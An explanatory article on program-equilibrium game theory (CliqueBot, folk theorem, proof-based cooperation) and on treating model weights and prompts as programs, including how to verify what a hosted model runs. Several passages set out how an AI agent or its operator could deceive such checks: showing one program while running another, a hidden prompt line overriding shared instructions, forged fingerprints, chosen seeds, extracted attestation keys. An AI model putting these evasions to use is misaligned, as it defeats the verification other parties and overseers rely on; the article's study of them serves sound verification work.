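# Neural network weights and natural-language prompts as the code in open-source games

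## Games in which players submit programs that read each other

In an open-source game, also called a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the text of the other players' programs and outputs its player's action. Game theorists study these games because they can make cooperation stable where ordinary game theory predicts that everyone defects. They developed the theory for short, readable computer code written in a language with agreed rules. But many of the agents that now act for people and companies are neural networks, and often two of them differ only in a page of English instructions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore count model weights and company bylaws as programs alongside software in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Whether the older results apply to such programs depends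 on which properties of code those results require.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The table below uses the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) call traditional in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

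| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting whatever player 2 does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Player 2 can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

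An old reply to this is that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reason alike and make the same choice, so they are really choosing between 3 each and 1 each. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and calls it "clearly an unusual argument!" He replaced the people with computer programs that could read each other and asked what would have to be true for cooperation to make sense, without trying to settle whether the original argument is sound.

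### Program games and program equilibrium

Start from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which player $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$ and a payoff function $u_i$. In the program game built on it, player $i$ chooses a program $p_i$ from a set of allowed programs. Running $p_1$ on the text of $p_2$ yields a probability distribution over player 1's actions, written $p_1(p_2) \in \Delta(A_1)$, and running $p_2$ on the text of $p_1$ does the same for player 2. Each player's payoff is the expected payoff in the original game when both distributions are drawn independently:

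$$U_i(p_1, p_2) = u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\, p_2(p_1)\big)$$

A pair $(p_1^*, p_2^*)$ is a program equilibrium if neither player can raise its own $U_i$ by submitting a different allowed program while the other's program stays fixed. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined it this way for any number of players. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe it as an equilibrium between designers, which helps distinguish the designer's choice of program from the action that the program determines.

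If two programs each begin by running the other to find out what it will do, neither finishes. The set of allowed programs therefore has to exclude such cases. Tennenholtz did this by using a language without loops, in which every program stops.

DefectBot is a program that ignores its input and always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since neither player can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise can be reproduced as a program equilibrium with programs that ignore their input. So letting players read each other's programs adds equilibrium outcomes but does not remove the bad one, mutual defection.

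### CliqueBot

CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If CliqueBot plays DefectBot, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects and each player gets 1. A player who submitted DefectBot instead of CliqueBot would also get 1 against DefectBot.

To see that two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, hold player 2's CliqueBot fixed and let player 1 try anything else. The replacement may be very clever, but its text is not CliqueBot's, so player 2's program defects. If the replacement cooperates with probability $q$, player 1 expects

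$$q \cdot 0 + (1-q) \cdot 1 = 1 - q,$$

which is at most 1. Keeping CliqueBot gives 3. The same calculation holds with the players exchanged, so no unilateral change of program pays.

This is consistent with the dominance argument, which compares player 1's options while holding player 2's *action* fixed. In the program game, player 2's *program* is fixed, and its action depends on what player 1 submits. Player 1 can get the payoff of 5 only if player 2 cooperates, but player 2's program stops cooperating when player 1 changes the text of its own program.

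Howard, who called CliqueBot MIRROR, imagined a tournament in which five copies of it and five unconditional defectors each play every other entrant once. With the standard payoffs, each defector gets 9 points (nine games at 1) and each MIRROR gets 17 (four games at 3 and five at 1). But CliqueBot is not the best program against every opponent. Against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot's exact text, DefectBot gets 5 and CliqueBot gets 1.

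### The folk theorem

Text comparison can support much more than mutual cooperation. Two terms are needed to say how much. A player's minimax value is the payoff it can secure when the others choose their strategies to hold it down:

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

Here $s_{-i}$ denotes the strategies of all players except $i$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the value is 1 for each player, because the worst the opponent can do is defect, and the best response to defection earns 1. A set of payoffs is feasible if some choice of strategies, possibly randomised, produces it.

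Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax value. This result is called the folk theorem for program games, after similar theorems about repeated games, where players deter cheating by threatening to punish it in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so the program itself must contain the punishment.

The proof builds one long CliqueBot. Pick a target strategy for each player, with payoffs that meet the condition. Then write a single text that contains all the target strategies and, for each player, the strategies with which the others would hold that player to its minimax value. The text gives these instructions:

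1. Compare every other player's program with this one.
2. If player $j$'s program differs, play your part in the punishment of player $j$.
3. If all the programs match, play your part of the target.

Every player submits this text. A built-in index identifies which player each running copy acts for, so identical texts can play different parts. If one player submits something else, the others' programs detect the mismatch and punish that player, who then gets at most its minimax value, which is no higher than its payoff under the target outcome.

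In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax value of 1, because a player receiving less could submit DefectBot and guarantee at least 1.

The theorem also allows unequal outcomes. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 4. Both averages exceed 1, so it is a program equilibrium for both players to submit a program that prescribes this arrangement and defects if the other program's text differs. Player 1 would prefer the equilibrium in which each player gets 3, but cannot bring it about alone. The folk theorem identifies which outcomes could be stable but does not predict which one the players will reach.

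The idea took about twenty years to reach this form. Howard credits Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers, which encode their programs, written on their foreheads. As his paper was going to press, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had already established the self-recognition result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) recast the setting as a "machine game" between Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He noted that the result extends to any outcome that each player can enforce with a single punishing action, and left the proof as an exercise. Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium", added randomised actions and provided the full theorem.

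### One extra space

If a player adds a space at the end of a line in CliqueBot, the new program follows the same rule, and its author wants the same thing. But when it plays the original, both comparisons fail, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

Howard already noted that extra spaces in the code would split the population into many types that cooperate only among themselves. Differences in programming language are worse. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python will defect against each other. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call such equilibria "extremely fragile" and give the example of two communities that happen to write slightly different CliqueBots.

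The two mismatched CliqueBots are not in equilibrium, because either author would gain 2 by submitting an exact copy of the other's text. But they submit at the same time, and the theory does not determine which of the endless variants they should write, so they need to have agreed on the exact text beforehand.

Howard proposed fixing this by comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for this game, so that the programs could differ everywhere else. The subroutines must still match exactly. Later approaches do not require matching text. The proof-based FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduces the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

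### What the theory needs from code

These games rely on four properties of code: it has a fixed meaning, other programs can read it, it is what runs, and it can refer to itself.

The programming language gives a submitted program its fixed meaning. Tennenholtz has the players write in an agreed language with "obvious semantics", and a program that fails to determine a valid action earns its author a heavy penalty. When players submit lists of numbers instead, someone has to specify the meaning separately. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) does this explicitly. In its simplest model, each player submits one number, $\theta_i$, and player $i$ cooperates with probability $\sigma(\theta_i + \gamma\theta_{-i})$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$, which neither player submits, sets how strongly a player's behaviour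 responds to the opponent's number. If player 1 submits 1 and player 2 submits −1, player 1 cooperates with probability 0.73 when $\gamma = 0$ and 0.5 when $\gamma = 1$. With the standard payoffs, the paper's formula gives a threshold of $\gamma = 3/7$. Players who start near the midpoint and adjust their own numbers for their own gain move toward defection below the threshold and toward cooperation above it.

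Readability means that each program receives the other's full text and can make use of it. CliqueBot only compares characters, which is about the least demanding way to read a program, but even the full text it needs for this is often unavailable. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption and point out that outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights.

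The text that the opponent reads must also be the text that runs. Tennenholtz bases this on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. One computer holds, compares and executes the files. Critch and colleagues likewise suppose that each side sees the other's "true operating procedures". Without that guarantee the equilibrium fails, because a player could display CliqueBot while running DefectBot and score 5 against every player actually running CliqueBot.

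CliqueBot must compare its opponent's program with its own, but it cannot simply contain a copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by adding a term for "my program" to the language. Howard solved it without such a term. His program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that passage in quotation marks, which is true only of its own text. His BASIC version takes 37 lines.

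### Networks, language models and prompts

A neural network is a calculation that passes a list of numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the output, such as one score for each available action. The arrangement of units is called the network's architecture, and together with the weights it determines what the network computes. People rarely choose weights by hand. A training procedure usually starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them that improve the output.

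The same game strategy can exist as code or as neural network weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models write strategies for three miniature Atari games in both forms. The code is a Python program. The network has 600 inputs describing a small grid, two intermediate layers of 32 units and 6 outputs, one per action. It has roughly 20,000 weights, which is very small by current standards. A Python strategy might contain a line telling the player to move left when an obstacle is near, but in the network any such rule would be spread across thousands of multiplications. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner favour submitted code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify, over "opaque neural weights".

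A language model is a large neural network trained on text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. A prompt is natural-language text that gives a model instructions, such as "cooperate if the other player's instructions commit it to cooperating with you, and otherwise defect". Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe dealings between language models, where people provide prompts as the programs and the models interpret them. CliqueBot's comparison works on prompts without any change, since a prompt is a string of characters. But the rule in the example prompt becomes an action only when a model interprets it, and different models may interpret it differently.

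## What counts as the program when it is a network or a prompt

A player can use a language model in a program game by submitting the model's weights, so that the network itself computes the action, by submitting a prompt that a model then interprets, or by having the model write ordinary code and submitting that. The theory needs the submitted program to have a fixed meaning, be readable, match the program that runs, and be able to refer to itself. Each of the three options makes different requirements harder to meet.

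### Weights, prompts and code written by a model

Weights have a fairly definite meaning, because once the players agree on an architecture and on rules of arithmetic, the weights determine the output for every input. The biggest loss is readability, since an opponent can receive all 20,000 or so weights of a small game-playing network and still not know whether it ever cooperates. Self-reference is also awkward, because Howard's trick of quoting part of a program inside itself has no obvious counterpart in a list of trained weights. Cooper and colleagues assume that every program has access to its own source code. For a network, ordinary software around it has to supply its weights, or a short fingerprint of them, as an extra input, and that software then becomes part of the program.

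A prompt has nearly the opposite difficulties to a network. Anyone can read it, and it can refer to itself as "these instructions". But its meaning depends on the model that runs it, and the text does not show which model that is or what else the model receives. This makes it harder to assume that the program has a fixed meaning, or that what the opponent sees is what acts.

Code that a model writes keeps all four properties, since it is ordinary code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use language models this way in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. The model reads the opponent's code while it writes, and the finished code takes no program as input. The code is therefore written for one particular opponent, whereas CliqueBot contains a rule for meeting any opponent. How well the model writes code remains uncertain.

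### Specifying the whole program

People who audit commercial language models already need an exact description of what a provider has promised to run. The description in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) covers the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed of the random number generator. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds the software around the network: the tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered fragments called tokens; the templates and hidden instructions that a provider wraps around a user's text; and the rule for when to stop. A network in a program game also needs an encoding that turns the opponent's program into input numbers and a rule that turns the output numbers into an action.

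These details can change the payoffs. Suppose a network's scores translate into a probability of 0.6 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting. Software that always takes the higher-scoring action cooperates every time, and two copies of the program get 3 each. Software that samples from the probabilities makes each copy defect 40% of the time, and each then expects

$$3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)(0.6) + 1(0.4)^2 = 2.44.$$

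Temperature, a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, has intermediate effects. With the same weights, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of cooperating, from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises the probability from 0.6 to about 0.69.

For a prompt, let $t$ be the submitted text and $x$ the opponent's program. The action comes from

$$a \sim M_{\theta, s}(c, t, x),$$

where $M_{\theta,s}$ is the interpreter model with weights $\theta$ and sampling settings $s$, and $c$ is everything else in the model's input. Changing $\theta$, $s$ or $c$ gives a different program even though $t$ stays the same. If the organiser of the game supplies one interpreter with one context and one group of settings, that interpreter takes the place of Tennenholtz's agreed programming language, and the text alone identifies the program. If each player brings their own model, the opponent needs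 to know $\theta$, $s$ and $c$ as well.

Two players can submit the same prompt, "cooperate if the other player's instructions commit it to cooperating with you, and otherwise defect", and still act differently. Player 1's model may treat a conditional promise as a commitment and cooperate. Player 2's model may treat neither prompt as a commitment until the other is one, and defect. Player 1 then gets 0 and Player 2 gets 5.

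A player often knows only the interpreter's name. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that model names in hosted services are claims, even for models with public weights, because many users rent access to those models instead of running them. Song lists ways a provider could save money without telling anyone: a smaller model under heavy load, coarser rounding of the weights, skipped layers, a shortened context, a cheaper hidden prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, or a stored answer to a similar question. Some departures from the named model are accidental. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some matched the reference version only 61–72% of the time on coarse statistics about tool use. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from appearing. In a program game, any of these would change a player's program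 after submission, possibly without the player's knowledge.

### Feeding one network's weights to another

Lin and colleagues chose code partly because they see two "insurmountable obstacles" to giving one network the weights of another. The first is that each network must grow to take in the other, and the second is that many different lists of weights compute the same function.

The miniature Atari network described earlier shows how the growth works. It has 20,486 weights, counting one adjustable constant for each unit. Suppose each player has such a network, and player 1's network takes player 2's weights as additional inputs. Each of the 32 units in its first layer needs a new weight for each of the 20,486 inputs, so player 1's network grows to 676,038 weights. Player 2's network must then take all of those as inputs, which increases its size to about 21.7 million weights. Player 1's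 network must then grow again, to about 693 million.

Two networks cannot each take all of the other's weights as input if their first layers are fully connected and have more than one unit. If the networks have $N_1$ and $N_2$ weights and $h$ units in each first layer, they need $N_1 \geq hN_2$ and $N_2 \geq hN_1$. Together these give $N_1 \geq h^2 N_1$, which is impossible when $h$ is more than 1.

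But the argument assumes that the reading network has a separate set of weights for every number it reads. Howard's 37-line program can compare itself with a file of any length because it applies the same few instructions to each character in turn. A network can also reuse its weights across inputs, as language models do when they process texts of different lengths. The obstacle therefore rules out only one simple design, though other designs can need a lot of computing resources to read a large network. Lin and colleagues describe language models as able to take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, while the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights.

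Different lists of weights can compute the same function because a hidden unit is defined only by its connections. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes only the order in which the next layer adds up the same terms. A layer of 32 units has 32! orderings, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$. The Atari network has two such layers, so at least $(32!)^2$ lists of weights, or about $7 \times 10^{70}$, compute its function.

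Like reordering, rescaling weights can produce duplicates. If a unit replaces negative sums with zero, doubling its incoming weights and its constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects more of these symmetries, such as adding the same number to every final score, which leaves the resulting probabilities unchanged. Lin and colleagues point out that training from different random starting weights can also produce networks that behave alike but have very different weights.

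A network that learned to read raw lists of weights would have to discover that all these lists are equivalent. Han and colleagues describe several families of networks that take weights as input and give the same result for every ordering of the hidden units, for example by treating the input network as a graph of connected units. Lin and colleagues' statement that there is "currently no viable solution" to the problem of equivalent lists is therefore too strong. But Han and colleagues also report that symmetry principles from idealised settings often fail to carry over to large models, and they call reading networks of many different architectures with a single model a largely unsolved goal.

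### CliqueBot on weights

CliqueBot avoids both obstacles because it compares weights without interpreting them. The cost is that it treats many harmless differences as defection.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, changes at least some of its weights. After a single small update, an exact comparison of the weights fails, even if the network would still take the same action against every opponent. Reordering the hidden units also makes it fail, although the network still computes the same function. In both cases the two programs defect against each other, as they would if their source code differed by one space.

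Rounding is a less clear case. Providers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, and the rounded copy usually behaves much, but not exactly, like the original. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted a 32-billion-weight model to run entirely on whole numbers, mostly with 8-bit weights. The converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. A player could reasonably want to cooperate with such a copy, or not want to.

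Players could partly fix this by agreeing to sort the hidden units by their incoming weights before comparing, so that reordered copies match again. A similar convention can undo rescaling. Fine-tuned copies are harder to match because their units correspond only approximately. Han and colleagues note that factoring out the symmetries often turns into a matching problem that takes a great deal of computation to solve at scale.

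Another repair would be to accept any weights within some distance of one's own. But an opponent can then search within that distance for weights that defect against CliqueBot, and training is well suited to this search. If any exist, submitting them earns 5 against a program that accepts them, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

CliqueBot on weights can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a program that differs from its own. Suppose two players use the same language model, and each program cooperates when the other's weights are identical. Player 2 then privately prompts the model to defect. The weights still match, so player 1's program cooperates, and player 2 gets 5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. The original pair of programs is therefore not a program equilibrium. Players who rent the same hosted model are in this position, since their weights match and their prompts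 are usually private.

If the comparison covers the whole specification, prompts included, ordinary differences can prevent a match, because each agent's prompt may contain its own user's name, files and instructions. Howard's remedy of comparing only the relevant subroutine does not carry over to prompts, which have no subroutines in that sense. The model processes the entire context together, and the private part can include a line instructing it to disregard the shared part.

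### Published hashes and repeated runs

All of this assumes that the disclosed program is the one that acts. In Tennenholtz's setup, a single shared computer runs every player's program, which guarantees this. But an opponent's model usually runs on the opponent's or a provider's servers.

The safeguard that requires the least computation is a hash, a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. A player who publishes the hash of its weights and prompt cannot later substitute others and claim they were there from the start. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe commitments, which work similarly and also let the owner reveal chosen parts of the data and prove that they belong to it. Hashing takes very little computation compared with running a model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic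 Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all the intermediate values of one run takes 5.8 milliseconds.

A hash identifies a file but does not show which file is running, or even that the player has the identified file. DefectBot's author, for example, can copy CliqueBot's published hash.

If the opponent discloses the file itself, player 1 can run it on the same input and compare the answers. This works well for ordinary code but often fails for language models, even when everyone is honest, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-weight model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely token and so added no deliberate randomness.

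The cause is rounding: computers store most of these numbers with limited precision, so $(a + b) + c$ can differ in its last digits from $a + (b + c)$. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token is then based on different text. In a program game, a network whose scores for cooperating and defecting are nearly tied may therefore choose differently depending on how many requests are in the batch.

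Engineers can remove this variation, and the overhead of doing so has been falling. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines produced 1,000 identical outputs from an 8-billion-weight model at about 61.5% overhead, which the developers of the serving software SGLang later cut to about 34%. One user's request for identical outputs can also slow other users' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one such request slowed its entire batch by 56%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes routines for the company's own model with minimal overhead. *Vosti* (2026) goes beyond testing and verifies, under stated assumptions, that a serving system gives each request the same answer however it batches the work.

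With such routines, a player can check a disclosed program by running it once and looking for an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues caution that this works only with the same model, software and type of chip. Two players with different types of chip still need a test that tolerates small discrepancies.

### Statistical tests

Model equality testing needs the least cooperation from the other side. The tester collects answers from the hosted model and from a trusted copy, then checks whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. *From Models to Services* (2026) summarises results in which the test, with an average of ten samples per prompt, detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance of detecting a real alteration. Running a trusted copy requires the weights. For a closed model, a customer can only compare the service's current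 answers with its earlier ones, which reveals changes but cannot show which model was running originally.

Karvonen and colleagues get much more information from each answer by sharing the random seed. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on a common sampling procedure that adds a random number to each token's score, scaled by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the same random numbers. The verifier runs the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the random numbers, and measures how far the provider's token falls below the highest total at each position. In an honest run, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and most of the others are near ties. The method distinguishes a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

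The provider does no extra work, and the verifier runs one pass through the model. That pass is often three to five times faster than generating the answer, since the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Small changes are harder to catch across different chips. With one of the models, ordinary variation between two types of GPU partly hid a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Other methods require the provider to send fingerprints of the network's internal activity. *TOPLOC* uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and, in its own tests, detected changes of model, prompt or precision without error. Karvonen and colleagues found that it did not reliably detect subtler changes such as rounding. They also object in principle that a provider could write any text it liked, run the real model over it, and send valid fingerprints. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could write "defect" by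 hand and then produce the internal activity that goes with it.

Evidence that accumulates over many tokens is poorly suited to one-shot games, where a player could run the disclosed program for every test question and DefectBot for the game itself. With a shared seed, a verifier can at least examine the player's answer in the game. Karvonen and colleagues say that single tokens usually carry too little signal, although if the trusted copy strongly favours "cooperate", rounding is unlikely to explain "defect".

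The seed has to come from a neutral source. If player 2's program cooperates with probability 0.6 and player 2 may choose the seed, player 2 can try seeds until one gives "defect", and the run will still pass every check. If the opponent learns the seed in advance, it can predict an action that was meant to be random. Solberg's system derives the seed from a number that the client supplies.

All of these checks except the comparison with a service's own past require the weights, and Token-DiFR and the fingerprints also require the full prompt. Song objects that customers of closed models never have the weights. An opponent that keeps its prompt private is in the same position as a closed provider.

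### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the signature traces back to the manufacturer. A remote player can check this signed measurement before relying on the machine. For language models, the processor and the GPU each provide one. The measurement identifies a player's program only if it covers the weights and the prompt, or if the measured software checks them when loading them.

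This adds little overhead. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and less with larger batches and inputs. Attestation also works well with non-deterministic inference, because it verifies which software is running, so nobody has to reproduce the output.

The guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys and on secrets stored in the hardware staying private. In 2025, researchers showed that two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, can break it. Both place a device between the memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the attacks to how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and fixing this requires new hardware. Intel (2025) responded that its protections still do not aim to cover physical attacks of this type.

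*TEE Anchor* adds that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack, since someone has to install the device. The strength of an attestation in a program game therefore depends heavily on who owns the machine. If player 2's program runs in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the game, an attestation is strong evidence. If it runs on player 2's own server, player 2 has both physical access and a reason to cheat. A player who extracts the signing keys can run DefectBot while attesting to CliqueBot.

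### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The system turns the entire calculation into many equations over whole numbers. The prover shows that it knows intermediate values satisfying all of them, and the verifier can check this with little work. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights.

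In the table below, the figures for zkLLM (2024) come from Xia and colleagues, and those for Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's own Sable (both autumn 2026) come from Solberg's paper. The hardware and security levels differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model proved | Reported speed on one GPU | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 200 kB | Yes |
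| FlashProve | 400.7 billion weights, 16.15 billion used per token | about 111 tokens per second, in batches | about 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |

Proving is still expensive compared with ordinary use of the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Two companies settling one valuable contract could easily afford that, but a provider answering millions of questions could not.

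The proofs also deal with non-determinism by changing the program. A proof needs an exact function, so both systems replace the original model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same output for the same input. In a program game, the players would have to submit and run the whole-number version. A proof about that version is no evidence about the original, which sometimes gives a different output, as the 86.3% figure shows.

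Proof systems differ in how much of a model's output they cover. By Solberg's account, FlashProve's default setting checks a single token, the most likely one after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. That would be enough for a game in which the model reads two short prompts and answers with one word, but not for one in which it writes a page of reasoning before acting, unless every token of the reasoning also had a proof. Sable covers a whole reply, including random sampling, but it reveals information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them completely. It therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

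Song's FlashProve-Next instead has the provider commit to its hidden prompts along with the weights and run the model normally, with no whole-number version. Afterwards, the provider proves that a random selection of the steps was correct within rounding error. This would catch a player who keeps the shared weights but adds a secret instruction to defect. The implementation is at an early stage, and one proof for a 0.6-billion-weight model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

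Because the system checks only a sample of tokens, it can miss changes to the output, and these matter more in games than in commerce. With the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens and stay within the system's tolerance. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. In a game, a single changed token can turn "cooperate" into "defect". A proof that examined 105 randomly chosen tokens from a 500-token answer would miss one altered token about four times in five.

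There is also a problem of timing. A player can check an attestation before the game begins. A proof of inference exists only after the opponent's model has acted, so player 1's program has to choose without it. The organiser could collect both actions and proofs and fine anyone whose proof fails, much as Tennenholtz penalises programs that produce no valid action. Displaying CliqueBot and running DefectBot gains 2, the difference between 5 and 3. If the check catches the substitution with probability $d$, a fine $F$ removes the gain when

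$$5 - dF < 3, \quad \text{or} \quad F > 2/d.$$

A proof that always catches it needs a fine of just over 2. At one chance in five, the fine must exceed 10.

CliqueBot requires only that both players point to the same published commitment, covering weights, prompt and settings, and that each proves the committed program produced its action. They can then cooperate without either one seeing the weights. A player who wants to cooperate with a different program has to find out what that program will do.

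## Proving what a neural network will do

The most demanding way to find out what another program will do is to prove it, as the proof-based FairBot tries to do. A program that searches for a proof forever never acts, so Critch and colleagues study a version with a length limit, DUPOC(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It receives the opponent's source code and follows these steps:

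1. Search all texts of up to $k$ characters for a valid proof that the opponent cooperates when given DUPOC(k)'s source code.
2. If a proof turns up, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

A proof here is a text written in a formal system, such as the standard axioms for whole numbers, so that a simple program can check every step. Even proving that an unconditional cooperator cooperates takes more than 10 characters, so DUPOC(10) defects against it. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates.

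If DUPOC's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and in a sound system that proof means the opponent does cooperate. With the standard payoffs, a player facing DUPOC can therefore get at most 3, and never the 5 for exploiting it. If two copies of DUPOC cooperate, they are a program equilibrium.

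### Why two copies cooperate

Both copies cooperate once $k$ is large enough, even though each is looking for a proof about the other's search, which seems to go on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out and both copies would defect.

The argument adapts Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let $C$ be the statement "both copies cooperate", and let $\Box X$ mean "$X$ has a proof". Leave the length limit aside for a moment. DUPOC's code guarantees that

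$$\Box C \rightarrow C,$$

because both copies run the same search, and a copy that finds such a proof cooperates. Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove this implication, it can also prove $C$. The steps are:

1. Construct a sentence $\Psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\Psi$ has a proof, then both copies cooperate", or $\Box\Psi \rightarrow C$. Logic allows such self-reference, much as Howard's quoting trick allows a program to refer to its own text.
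2. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Writing out a check of that proof gives a second proof, of the statement "$\Psi$ has a proof". Put this together with $\Psi$ itself, and $C$ follows. So if $\Psi$ has a proof, $C$ has one too: $\Box\Psi \rightarrow \Box C$.
3. DUPOC's code turns a proof of $C$ into cooperation, so $\Box\Psi \rightarrow C$.
4. But $\Box\Psi \rightarrow C$ is equivalent to $\Psi$. Steps 2 and 3 have therefore proved $\Psi$.
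5. Since $\Psi$ now has a proof, step 3 gives $C$.

No step assumes that the copies cooperate, and the only fact about them that the argument uses is the first implication.

The copies find only proofs of up to $k$ characters, so the proof they need might be too long. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for this limit. The proof has to mention $k$, but even a large number takes few characters to write (a billion has ten digits). The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits once $k$ is large enough. Critch and colleagues leave open how large $k$ must be for particular programs.

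By the same theorem, two copies of CUPOD(k), a program that seems friendlier, surprisingly both defect when $k$ is large. CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and each copy finds such a proof about the other.

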